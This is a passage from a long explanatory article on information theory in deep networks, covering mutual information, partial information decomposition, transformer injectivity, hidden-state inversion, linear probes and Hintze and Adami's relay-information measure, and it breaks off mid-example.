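# Information relays in deep networks: how to find the layers and pathways that carry input information forward

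## Layers, information and what counts as a relay

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. The trained network takes in an input, such as an image or text, transforms it layer by layer and produces an output, such as the name of an object or a prediction of the next word. Some parts of the network matter more to that output than others. An information relay is a part that carries information about the input toward the output. It may be one neuron, a set of neurons, a whole layer, or a component specific to language models. The message is the variable that a researcher tracks through the network, such as the class of an image or the object that a question is about.

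A trained network's weights do not readily show which parts perform which function. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, give two reasons for finding out. Knowing could help people trust systems that are otherwise black boxes. It may also help explain catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose its first skill when it learns a second, which may depend on how far the network keeps its functions in separate places.

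### Neurons, layers and the forward pass

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a nonlinear function. With three inputs the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

and the neuron's output, its activation, is a = f(z). The function f might be the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without some such bend, a stack of layers would amount to a single linear transformation, however many layers it had.

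A layer is a group of neurons that operate in parallel. In a feedforward network, each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, so the lecture notes *Neural Networks* (2026) describe the entire computation as a composition of functions. A forward pass is one run of this computation from input to output. Hidden layers are the layers between the input and the output.

Hintze and Adami studied a small network that classifies handwritten numerals from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 grey-scale images. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 input values. These feed one hidden layer of 20 neurons, which feeds ten output neurons, one for each numeral. The network's answer is the numeral whose output neuron has the highest activation. Each hidden neuron has 784 incoming weights, which determine what it responds to, and ten outgoing weights, which determine how it affects the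 output. Training can in principle leave either set at zero.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, and in a transformer information has two directions in which to travel: upward through the layers and sideways along the text. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds a record of where in the text the token stands. From there on every token position has its own column of computation. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the column as a residual stream: a running vector from which each component reads its input and to which it adds its output. Nothing overwrites the stream. If x is the vector that enters a layer at some position, the vector that leaves it is

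h = x + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

Attention brings information from other positions into the stream. An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the stream at each position. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position up to and including i. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector, then turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors, after a linear transformation that maps it to the stream's width. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". At the word "it", a head may give high weight to the positions of "chicken" and "road", which brings content from those two streams into the stream at "it". A layer has several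 heads in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and a stream 512 numbers wide.

The feed-forward network follows the attention heads. It has one hidden layer and processes each position separately, with the same weights at every position, so attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. A word early in the text can therefore influence the prediction only if one or more attention heads have moved information about it to the last position.

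Layer order also restricts these routes, because a head in layer 10 can read only what layers 1 to 9 have written, at its own position and at earlier ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head may therefore have to compute something itself even though an earlier position also computes it, because the earlier position does so only in a later layer. The number of possible routes is still large. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, says that models have from 12 to more than 100 layers, and gives 126 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

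### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much information a neuron or a layer holds, researchers use quantities from the theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. If the variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin with heads on both sides has none, since nobody is in doubt about the result. Ten equally likely numerals have log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

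Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that knowledge of another removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a faithful written record of it. The record removes all the uncertainty, so I(X;Y) is one bit. If the clerk writes down the wrong side 11 percent of the time, the record is still worth about half a bit. If the clerk writes at random, it is worth nothing. Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it registers every kind of dependence, linear or not.

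In the numeral network, a hidden neuron that is active for the numerals 0 to 4 and inactive for 5 to 9 has one bit of mutual information with the class. Identifying the class takes 3.32 bits, so 2.32 bits of uncertainty remain. Hintze and Adami reduce each neuron's activations to two values before calculating mutual information, which limits each neuron to at most one bit. By this measure, relaying the whole class takes at least four neurons.

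Conditional mutual information is what two variables still have in common for someone who already knows a third:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) can be smaller or larger than the plain mutual information I(X;Y). Suppose that two clerks, Y and Z, both record the coin toss X faithfully. Y's record provides one bit about X by itself, but nothing more to a reader who has seen Z's. For an example where it is larger, let Z be a second, independent coin toss, and let Y record only whether the two coins fell on the same side. Y alone provides no information about X, because "same" is as likely after heads as after tails. But a reader who knows Z can work out X from Y with certainty, so I(X;Y) is zero and I(X;Y|Z) is one bit.

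### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

The examples of the two clerks and the two coins show that the information in a group of neurons is not simply the sum of the information in each one. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same point with letters in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. Someone sends an encrypted letter and, separately, a letter with instructions for decrypting it. The recipient learns nothing about the message from either letter alone but can read all of it with both. If the sender instead writes the same unencrypted message in both letters, the recipient needs only one.

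Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts. Redundancy is the information that each source provides by itself. Each source may also have unique information, which it provides and the other does not. Synergy is the information that only the two together provide. Write R for redundancy, U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts and S for synergy. For sources X₁ and X₂ and target Y,

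I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

Three one-bit cases show the parts in their pure forms:

| Sources and target | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ are copies of Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | redundancy |
| Y is a copy of X₁; X₂ is an unrelated coin toss | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | unique to X₁ |
| Y records whether two independent coins match | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | synergy |

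Subtracting the second equation from the third gives I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S. Conditional mutual information therefore excludes the information about Y that both sources provide and includes the information they provide only together. If a neuron has an exact duplicate in its layer, its score is zero, even if its activation alone is enough to identify the class perfectly.

The equations have four unknowns, but ordinary information theory supplies only the three quantities on the left. These determine the difference R − S, the co-information, but not R and S separately. According to *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026), co-information shows net redundancy when it is positive and net synergy when it is negative. Separating the two requires a definition of redundancy, so any figure for the redundancy between two neurons depends on the definition used. For example, suppose the sources are two independent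 coins and the target is the pair of them. Williams and Beer's measure gives one bit of redundancy, and the equations then give one bit of synergy and no unique information. Critics objected that independent coins have nothing in common to be redundant. If redundancy in this case must equal the mutual information between the sources, it is zero, and each coin has one bit of unique information. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus, and some of the properties proposed for a redundancy measure are incompatible with each other.

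### The data processing inequality

Layers in a chain obey a simple limit. Let X be the input, M₁ the activations of the first hidden layer, M₂ those of the second, and so on up to the last hidden layer, M_L. If each layer receives its input only from the layer before it, then

I(X;M₁) ≥ I(X;M₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;M_L).

No layer can hold more information about the input X than the layer before it. The network computes M₂ from M₁ alone, so M₂ adds no information about X once M₁ is known, and I(X;M₂|M₁) = 0. The two layers together therefore hold only I(X;M₁) of information about X, and M₂ alone cannot hold more. For example, if two images produce the same activations in the third layer, no later layer can distinguish them. The same limit applies to information about any message that depends on the input, such as the class. The chain also gives I(M₁;Y) ≤ I(M₂;Y) ≤ … for the output Y, so each layer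 shares at least as much information with the output as the layer before it does.

All this holds only when the layers form a chain without bypasses. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) examines image networks in which extra connections carry data from early layers directly to late ones, and finds that some of the inequalities fail there. This is expected, because a late layer can use the bypass to recover information that the layer just before it had lost.

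In a transformer, the complete set of residual streams after layer 5 determines the complete set after layer 6, so the inequality holds between these sets. It does not hold for a single position. The stream at "it" starts from that word and its place in the sentence, and after an attention layer it may contain much more about "chicken". The inequality also does not hold from the output of one attention head or feed-forward network to the next, because the residual stream bypasses every component and each one reads a stream that many others have written to.

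The inequality also concerns only the amount of information, not how easily it can be read. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple linear readout can recover it only after much further processing.

### Presence, passage and use

"This layer carries the information" can mean three things. The information may be present in the layer, so that someone who looked at the activations could learn something about the message. It may pass through the layer, along connections that lead to the output. Or the output may depend on it there, so that changing what the layer holds would change what the network does. Presence is a statistical relationship between the message and the activations, while dependence is causal. A part of a network is a relay if information passes through it,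 which requires both a message in the activations and a working route onward.

Information can be present in a neuron without passing through it or affecting the output. For example, a very small network might report whether a numeral is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), a message of one bit. Hidden neuron A has activation 1 for low numerals and 0 for high ones. Its outgoing weight is 1, and the output neuron reports "low" whenever its input exceeds 0.5. If we add a neuron B with the same incoming weights as A but an outgoing weight of zero, B's activation is identical to A's on every image, so B also holds the full bit about the class. But B's contribution to the output is always zero, so reversing its activation would not change the output.

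Checking that B's activation agrees with the output as well as the input does not help. Because the network answers correctly, B shares the same one bit with both. To keep idle copies from being counted as relays, Hintze and Adami calculate their measure, relay information, conditional on the neurons outside the chosen set. They expect such copies to be rare in networks with one hidden layer and more common in deeper or recurrent networks and in brains. But in the extreme case of A and B, conditioning cannot identify the relay, because each neuron adds no information once the other is known. No statistic computed from activations alone can distinguish two neurons with identical activations, but here the outgoing weights show which one is the relay. In a large network, where one neuron's effect runs through many later layers, researchers usually have to change activations and observe the output,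 for example by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

Neuroscientists have long had to make the same distinction between information that is present and information that is used. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe a person who decides whether to eat an apple while an experimenter records brain activity. Activity from the region that registers ripeness may spill over into a neighbouring region that plays no part in the decision. Recordings from the neighbouring region will then be informative about both the apple and the choice. They write that "use implies causality", and they prefer evidence from direct intervention. For example, when Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion, they biased reports of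 perceived motion towards that direction. Baker and colleagues order the possible claims similarly, but between presence and use they add the claim that information is in a format later stages could easily read. Such information may still have no effect on anything.

A neuron can also carry a message without being necessary for the answer. If B has an outgoing weight of 1, like A, the output neuron receives 2 for low numerals and 0 for high ones. If either A or B is then removed, the output neuron receives 1 or 0, which still falls on the correct side of 0.5. Both neurons carry the message, but either one is enough to produce the correct answer, so an experimenter who removed neurons one at a time would find no relay. Hintze and Adami give this kind of redundancy as one reason why information measures and removal experiments disagree.

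The opposite error is to conclude that a neuron relays information because removing it damages the output. Suppose that B has a constant activation of 1, whatever the image, and that the output neuron reports "low" only when its input exceeds 1.5. With A and B in place, the output neuron receives 2 or 1 and answers correctly. With B set to zero, it receives 1 or 0 and never reports "low". B is therefore necessary for the correct output, but it holds no information, because a constant has no entropy.

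## Why the total amount of information does not tell layers apart

In many trained networks, every layer holds the same amount of information about the input, so relays can't be found by looking for layers where the amount changes. The data processing inequality allows the amount to fall from layer to layer but does not require it to. Language models keep the complete prompt in every layer, and ordinary networks with continuous activations usually map different images in a dataset to different activations.

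### Language models keep the whole prompt

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, are almost surely injective. With probability one, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token position. (A hidden state is the residual stream's vector at one position after a given layer.)

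The proof requires a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. All 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use activation functions smooth enough to meet this condition. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

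For two different prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either for all weights or only on a set with zero volume, just as a curve has zero area. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different hidden states is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts first differ at position i, one attention head can do this by making the last position attend almost entirely to position i and copy the token there. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. Training does not change this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume.

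Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. Rounding could also cause one, since real models round every number they compute. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in six models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They counted a pair as a collision if its states were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and again found no collisions. These are small samples of all possible prompts, but the closest pairs they inspected were near-duplicates, such as two pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at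 the end.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the proof to each layer separately and tested models of the Llama 3 and Qwen families. There were no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers.

In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues ended 10,000 different Wikipedia passages with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" whatever the passage, but the final-layer states at the last position all differed. The smallest distance between any two was 3.5 in Mistral 7B and 6.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The models had therefore kept information about the passage that was not needed to predict "dog".

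The last-token state M determines the prompt X, so H(X|M) = 0 and the mutual information I(X;M) equals H(X). This holds after every layer, so total information plotted against depth is a flat line. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output, the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the total does not drop there either. Comparing positions does not help much. States at later positions identify more tokens (the first fifty at position 50, the first five at position 5), but this follows from the direction of attention and would be equally true of a model with random weights.

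### Recovering the text

The same theorem makes it possible to recover a prompt from the hidden states. SipIt, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the model and the states at every position of one layer. It starts at the first position and runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials, and in practice far fewer, because SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. The last position's state alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to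 future work.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied a different search, also on GPT-2 small. At each position, the search starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding. Gradient descent adjusts this vector until the model's last-layer state is close to the observed one. The search then tests the nearest real tokens one by one. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5 percent. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the wider choice of candidates for the improvement, but the extra steps clearly mattered too, since 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates gave about 84 percent. On 100 prompts of the same kind, SipIt recovered everything and was 27 to 47 times as fast.

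The errors fell mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the vector leads the search to the wrong token. The embeddings of names, digits and technical terms lie farther from their neighbours, and the search recovered these tokens almost perfectly. The errors therefore come from the search, and the hidden states still determine the text.

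### Infinite or constant information in ordinary networks

Researchers first met a similar problem in networks that classify images. In a deterministic network, the same input always produces the same activations. If the activations are also continuous, even a layer with only a few neurons can encode its input in arbitrarily fine differences between real numbers. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that when the activation function always increases, as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) does, a continuous input has infinite mutual information with every hidden layer. If the input is instead one of a finite number of examples, the mutual information equals the entropy of the input for almost any choice of weights. With 4,096 equally likely examples, that is 12 bits in every layer before, during and after training.

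Published graphs nevertheless show the amount changing. The reason is that researchers usually divide the range of each activation into bins and calculate the mutual information from the bin numbers. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates the effect with 512 examples in four equally common classes. Suppose that a layer places the examples of each class in a tight cluster. The estimate then depends on the width of the bins:

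| Width of the bins | What shares a bin | Estimated information about the input |
|---|---|---|
| very narrow | nothing | 9 bits |
| wider than a cluster, narrower than the gaps between clusters | all examples of one class | 2 bits |
| wider than the whole arrangement | everything | 0 bits |

The activations are the same in all three rows. Adding random noise to the activations before the calculation has a similar effect, with noise strength in place of bin width. Both methods measure how the examples are arranged in space, in particular how far apart they are. Such estimates can even violate the data processing inequality. In one network that Geiger describes, a narrow third layer appeared to hold less information about the input than the wider fourth layer it fed.

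### The information-plane dispute

For several years researchers disagreed about what such estimates showed. The information plane plots a layer's information about the input against its information about the correct class. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used it to follow a small tanh network through training, dividing each neuron's output into 30 bins. According to Geiger, they saw information about the class rise quickly in a first phase, and information about the input slowly fall in a second. They called the second phase compression, and suggested that the network generalizes well to new examples because it discards irrelevant detail.

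Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU neurons, which output zero if the sum of their inputs is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The compression disappeared in every layer except the last, which had a different activation function.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes the difference to the shape of the activation function. During training, tanh activations pile up near −1 and 1, so they fall into fewer and fewer bins. ReLU activations have no upper limit and spread over more bins as they grow. Saxe and colleagues also found compression in a tanh network that generalized badly, and none in a linear network that generalized well.

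Goldfeld and colleagues made the question answerable by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it vary. Small amounts of noise did no harm. A network for recognizing handwritten digits made about 50 errors with or without it. In these noisy networks, the information about the input sometimes fell during training, and its changes followed the clustering of examples from the same class. Ordinary networks also formed such clusters, and the binned estimates tracked this clustering.

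The true mutual information in those networks could not have changed, so the apparent compression in the original graphs was clustering. Geiger reviewed the experiments on the proposed link between compression and generalization, and judged the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one. Many wide or convolutional layers keep nearly every example distinct in networks that classify very well, so compression cannot be necessary for generalization.

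### A smaller message and a limited reader

One remedy is to measure a layer's information about something smaller than the whole input, such as the class of a digit. The class has only 3.32 bits, so a layer's mutual information with it is always finite, and a dataset of reasonable size may be enough to estimate it. But this does not by itself distinguish the layers, because any layer that keeps all the images distinct has the full 3.32 bits about their class, and so do the raw pixels. Similarly, a hidden state that identifies the whole prompt also identifies everything the prompt determines, including the answer to any question about it.

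The second remedy is to limit the reader, the procedure that extracts the message from the activations. SipIt is a very powerful reader because it can run the entire model thousands of times. Badger (2026) tried a weaker one in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*. He froze a language model, took only the last-layer state at the last token, and trained a second network for about 24 hours on one H100 chip to reconstruct the text from that state. For three published models, this reader recovered 35 to 40 percent of the tokens in 16-token texts, but only 5 to 6 percent in 512-token texts. Badger concludes that the states contain little information about the input. Given the injectivity proof, it is more accurate to say that this reader could extract little information from them.

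Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the reader into a definition. Let V be a set of permitted readers. Each reader f receives a layer's activations m and assigns a probability f(y|m) to every possible value y of the message. The uncertainty that remains for the best permitted reader is

H_V(Y|M) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|M)],

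where E is the average over examples and inf is the lowest value that the readers can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that receive no activations and must guess from the overall frequencies. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(M→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|M).

The set V must allow a reader to ignore the activations, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it is usually lower. It also depends on direction, because predicting Y from M may be easy even when predicting M from Y is hard.

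### How a linear probe estimates usable information

The most common choice for V is the set of linear classifiers. A linear probe is a classifier of this kind that a researcher trains on a layer's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. It calculates

p = softmax(Wm + b),

where W and b are the probe's weights and biases, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to give the correct values of the message high probability. The researcher then applies the probe to new examples and averages −log₂ p(y), where y is the correct value. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the message gives the estimate. If the ten numerals are equally common and the average is 0.4 bits, the layer has about 3.32 − 0.4 = 2.92 bits of linearly usable information about the class. The estimate tends to be slightly low, because training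 may not find the best linear classifier.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear readers with bounded weights and activations, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. By contrast, the guarantee Goldfeld and colleagues derived for mutual information required 4 billion samples for one small noisy network.

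Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise with depth. Consider again two independent coin tosses, x₁ and x₂, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The message is whether the coins match. A hidden layer has two ReLU neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1):

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no match |
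| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no match |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | match |

A linear probe on x₁ and x₂ can at best give each answer a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information about the message is zero. A probe on the hidden layer only has to check whether h₁ − 2h₂ is closer to 0 or 1, so the usable information there is one bit. Meanwhile, the total information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1.5, because the hidden layer no longer shows which coin was tails when they differ. The mutual information with the message is one bit in both layers. The hidden layer adds no information about the message and only puts it in a form that a linear probe can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this is why a rise in usable information does not violate the data processing inequality.

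Probing every layer in this way gives a curve that can rise, level off or fall, which can help distinguish layers that build a readable representation from layers that pass it on. A linear probe is a reasonable choice because attention heads and feed-forward networks also begin by applying linear transformations to the stream. However, a low score may mean only that the message is in a nonlinear form that a later layer could still decode.

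### Why probes need controls

A high score can mislead as well, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may learn the task by itself. If a residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, a linear probe can usually fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,097 examples. Testing on new examples exposes this kind of memorization, but it may not be enough with text. Suppose the message is whether a word is a noun. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that can recognize individual words could learn a list of nouns. It would then score well on any layer that preserves the word's identity, even if the model had never computed parts of speech.

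Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model cannot have learned these labels, so any success on words seen in training comes from the word's identity and the probe's own learning. The gap between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task is called its selectivity. If a probe scores 95 percent on nouns and 93 percent on the random labels, the first score is weak evidence that the layer represents nouns, but it would be much stronger evidence if the second score were 60 percent.

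An untrained network is another useful control. In Badger's experiments with 512-token texts, the reader recovered 5.0 percent of tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token and 4.7 percent from one with random weights, so the first result is weak evidence of memory. The reader recovered 33.5 percent from a transformer trained to reproduce its input, so it could extract much more when the information was in a suitable form.

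A researcher can also subtract the information that is already readable elsewhere. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information, which is what a reader gains from a layer when the reader already has another variable, such as the word itself or an earlier layer. None of these controls shows that the network uses the message, because a copy of a relay neuron that the network does not use can pass them too.

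## Relay information: what passes through a chosen set of neurons

A probe does not use the network's prediction, so it cannot distinguish information that reaches the output from information that does not. Hintze and Adami proposed relay information, a measure that includes the prediction. Over a set of images, it compares the correct label of each image, the label that the network predicts, and the activations in a hidden layer. It estimates how much of the information shared by the two labels passes through a chosen set of neurons and not through the rest of the layer.

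### The definition

R is a chosen set of neurons in a hidden layer, and 0 is the set of all the other neurons in that layer. The input is the image's correct label, which has only 3.32 bits of entropy, and the output is the label that the network predicts. Other details of the image, such as the slant of the handwriting, do not count as input.

In a network without bypasses, any information the output shares with the input must pass through the hidden layer, so the total available for relaying is I(input; output), the mutual information between the correct and predicted labels. This is the full 3.32 bits for a network that never makes a mistake. Hintze and Adami trained their 20-neuron network to 96 percent accuracy, which would give about 2.95 bits if the errors fell evenly on the nine wrong answers. A network with random weights performs at chance, so it has almost no information to relay.

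To find the part of this total that involves R, Hintze and Adami start from the information that three variables share:

I(input; output; R) = H(input) + H(output) + H(R) − H(input, output) − H(input, R) − H(output, R) + H(input, output, R).

If three overlapping circles represent the entropies of the three variables, this is the area where all three overlap. Relay information is the same quantity with every entropy conditional on the remaining neurons:

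relay information of R = I(input; output; R | 0).

The condition is there because of idle neurons that copy a relay without affecting the output. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

relay information of R = I(input; output | 0) − I(input; output | R, 0).

The first term is the information the two labels still share given the activations in 0. The second is what they still share given the activations in the whole layer. The difference is the part that R accounts for.

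### A simpler form

The second term is zero if the layer fully determines the output. Someone who knows every activation in the layer can then work out the network's answer, so H(output | R, 0) = 0. The correct label cannot reduce an uncertainty that is already zero, which means that I(input; output | R, 0) = 0. What remains is

relay information of R = I(input; output | 0).

This is the input-output information that is not explained by the rest of the layer. The formula no longer contains the activations of R, so the score of a set depends only on the neurons outside it. If R is the whole layer, there are no neurons outside it and the score is I(input; output). If R is empty, the score is zero.

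If a network makes no mistakes, its output equals the input and the formula becomes H(input | 0), the uncertainty about the class that remains after reading the other neurons. If 15 of the 20 hidden neurons together always narrow the numeral down to two equally likely candidates, the other five have a relay information of one bit.

### One class or one attribute at a time

A set of neurons may relay a lot about one numeral and little about the others. For this case Hintze and Adami define a particular relay information. Let inputᵢ be 1 if the image shows numeral i and 0 if it does not, and let outputᵢ indicate in the same way whether the network's answer is i. Then

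relay information of R about numeral i = I(inputᵢ; outputᵢ; R | 0).

With ten equally common numerals, inputᵢ has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so no set of neurons can relay more than 0.47 bits about one numeral. The scores for different numerals should not be added up, because the ten yes-no questions overlap. For example, if an image shows a 3, it does not show a 7. The maximum scores add up to 4.69 bits, more than the 3.32 bits in the label.

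The same formula works for other attributes of the input. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, applied it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a state from each step to the next. In one task, the network receives input from a moving block and, after a delay, outputs the block's size, direction and brightness. Because the state also contains the history of the sequence, they calculated relay information separately for each attribute and time step, which showed where each attribute was among the 12 recurrent neurons. In LSTMs and GRUs, two designs with dedicated pathways for setting and clearing the state, the information settled into particular neurons within about three steps and stayed there. In plain recurrent networks, it moved from neuron to neuron,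 except when training had varied the length of the delay.

### Reducing activations to two values

Relay information is of little use when computed from exact activations. The exact value of a single tanh neuron in 0, the set of neurons outside the chosen set, is usually enough to identify the image and therefore both labels. When it is, I(input; output | 0) is zero, and so is the relay information of any set that leaves that neuron out.

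Hintze and Adami therefore sort each neuron's activations into two groups by k-means clustering. The algorithm places two centres on the scale from −1 to 1, assigns each activation to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Activations in one group then count as 0 and those in the other as 1. In earlier work they had split the activations at the median, which puts half the images on each side and so gives every neuron exactly one bit of entropy. They found this unsuitable for most neurons. If a neuron is active only for the numeral 7, for example, clustering separates the 7s from the rest and gives the neuron 0.47 bits, whereas a split at the median would divide the other nine numerals arbitrarily.

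Clustering breaks the equality between the definition and the simpler form, because the network still computes its output from the exact activations. Two images with the same pattern of 0s and 1s can produce different outputs, so the two-valued layer no longer determines the output, and I(input; output | R, 0) can be greater than zero.

Hintze and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron that would lose information in this way. Its activation is −1.0 for a large dark block, −0.2 for a small dark one, 0.2 for a small bright one and 1.0 for a large bright one. If this is the only neuron in its layer, the four kinds of block are equally common classes, and the network names them all correctly, then input and output share two bits, both of which pass through the neuron. Grouping the activations into two clusters separates negative from positive, which preserves brightness but loses size. The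 simpler form still gives two bits, but the definition gives 2 − 1 = 1.

This discrepancy does not affect comparisons between sets, because the subtracted term, I(input; output | R, 0), depends on the whole layer and not on how it is divided into R and 0. When both formulas use the same clustered activations, they differ by the same amount for every set and so rank the sets identically. The clustering can still change the ranking, because it loses more information from some neurons than from others.

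The definition and the simpler form agree exactly in networks whose neurons already have only two values, since the next layer receives nothing else. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) studied such networks in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*.

### Enough images for a million patterns

A layer of 20 binary neurons has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. If nearly every image had its own pattern, the neurons in 0 would again identify most images, and the estimated relay information would be too low. Entropy is usually estimated by counting how often each pattern occurs and putting these frequencies into the formula. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this method on random bits with a known entropy. With 1,000 samples, the estimate began to fall short at seven or eight bits per sample and eventually levelled off at log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits,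 however high the true entropy was. They judge 10,000 images to be enough for a layer of about ten binary neurons, and they criticize an earlier study for analysing layers of 20 with 60,000.

Hintze and Adami used the same numbers of neurons and images. They defend this by arguing that a trained layer uses very few of its possible patterns. Over the 60,000 images, they measured an entropy of 3.319 bits in the hidden layer, equivalent to about ten equally common patterns. This is believable because the estimate would have been close to its ceiling of 15.87 bits if most images had their own pattern. Nothnagel and Geiger found similarly low entropy in one of their MNIST networks, where the ten-neuron last hidden layer ended training at slightly more than log₂ 10 bits. In the training runs they plotted, however, the entropy was highest at the start. Relay information for a 20-neuron layer is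 therefore much less reliable in a network with little or no training.

### Three layers with two neurons

Two-neuron layers show what the measure detects and what it misses. Let M, Z and N be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. M is the class, for example whether a numeral is low or high. Z and N are details of the image unrelated to the class, such as whether the strokes are thick or thin. The XOR of two bits is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Each neuron has two possible values, and the neurons together determine the output, so the simpler form is exact.

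In the copying layer, both neurons and the output equal M. To score the first neuron, we condition on the second, which already determines M, so the score is I(M; M | M) = 0. The second neuron also scores 0. For the pair, there is nothing to condition on, so the score is I(M; M) = 1 bit.

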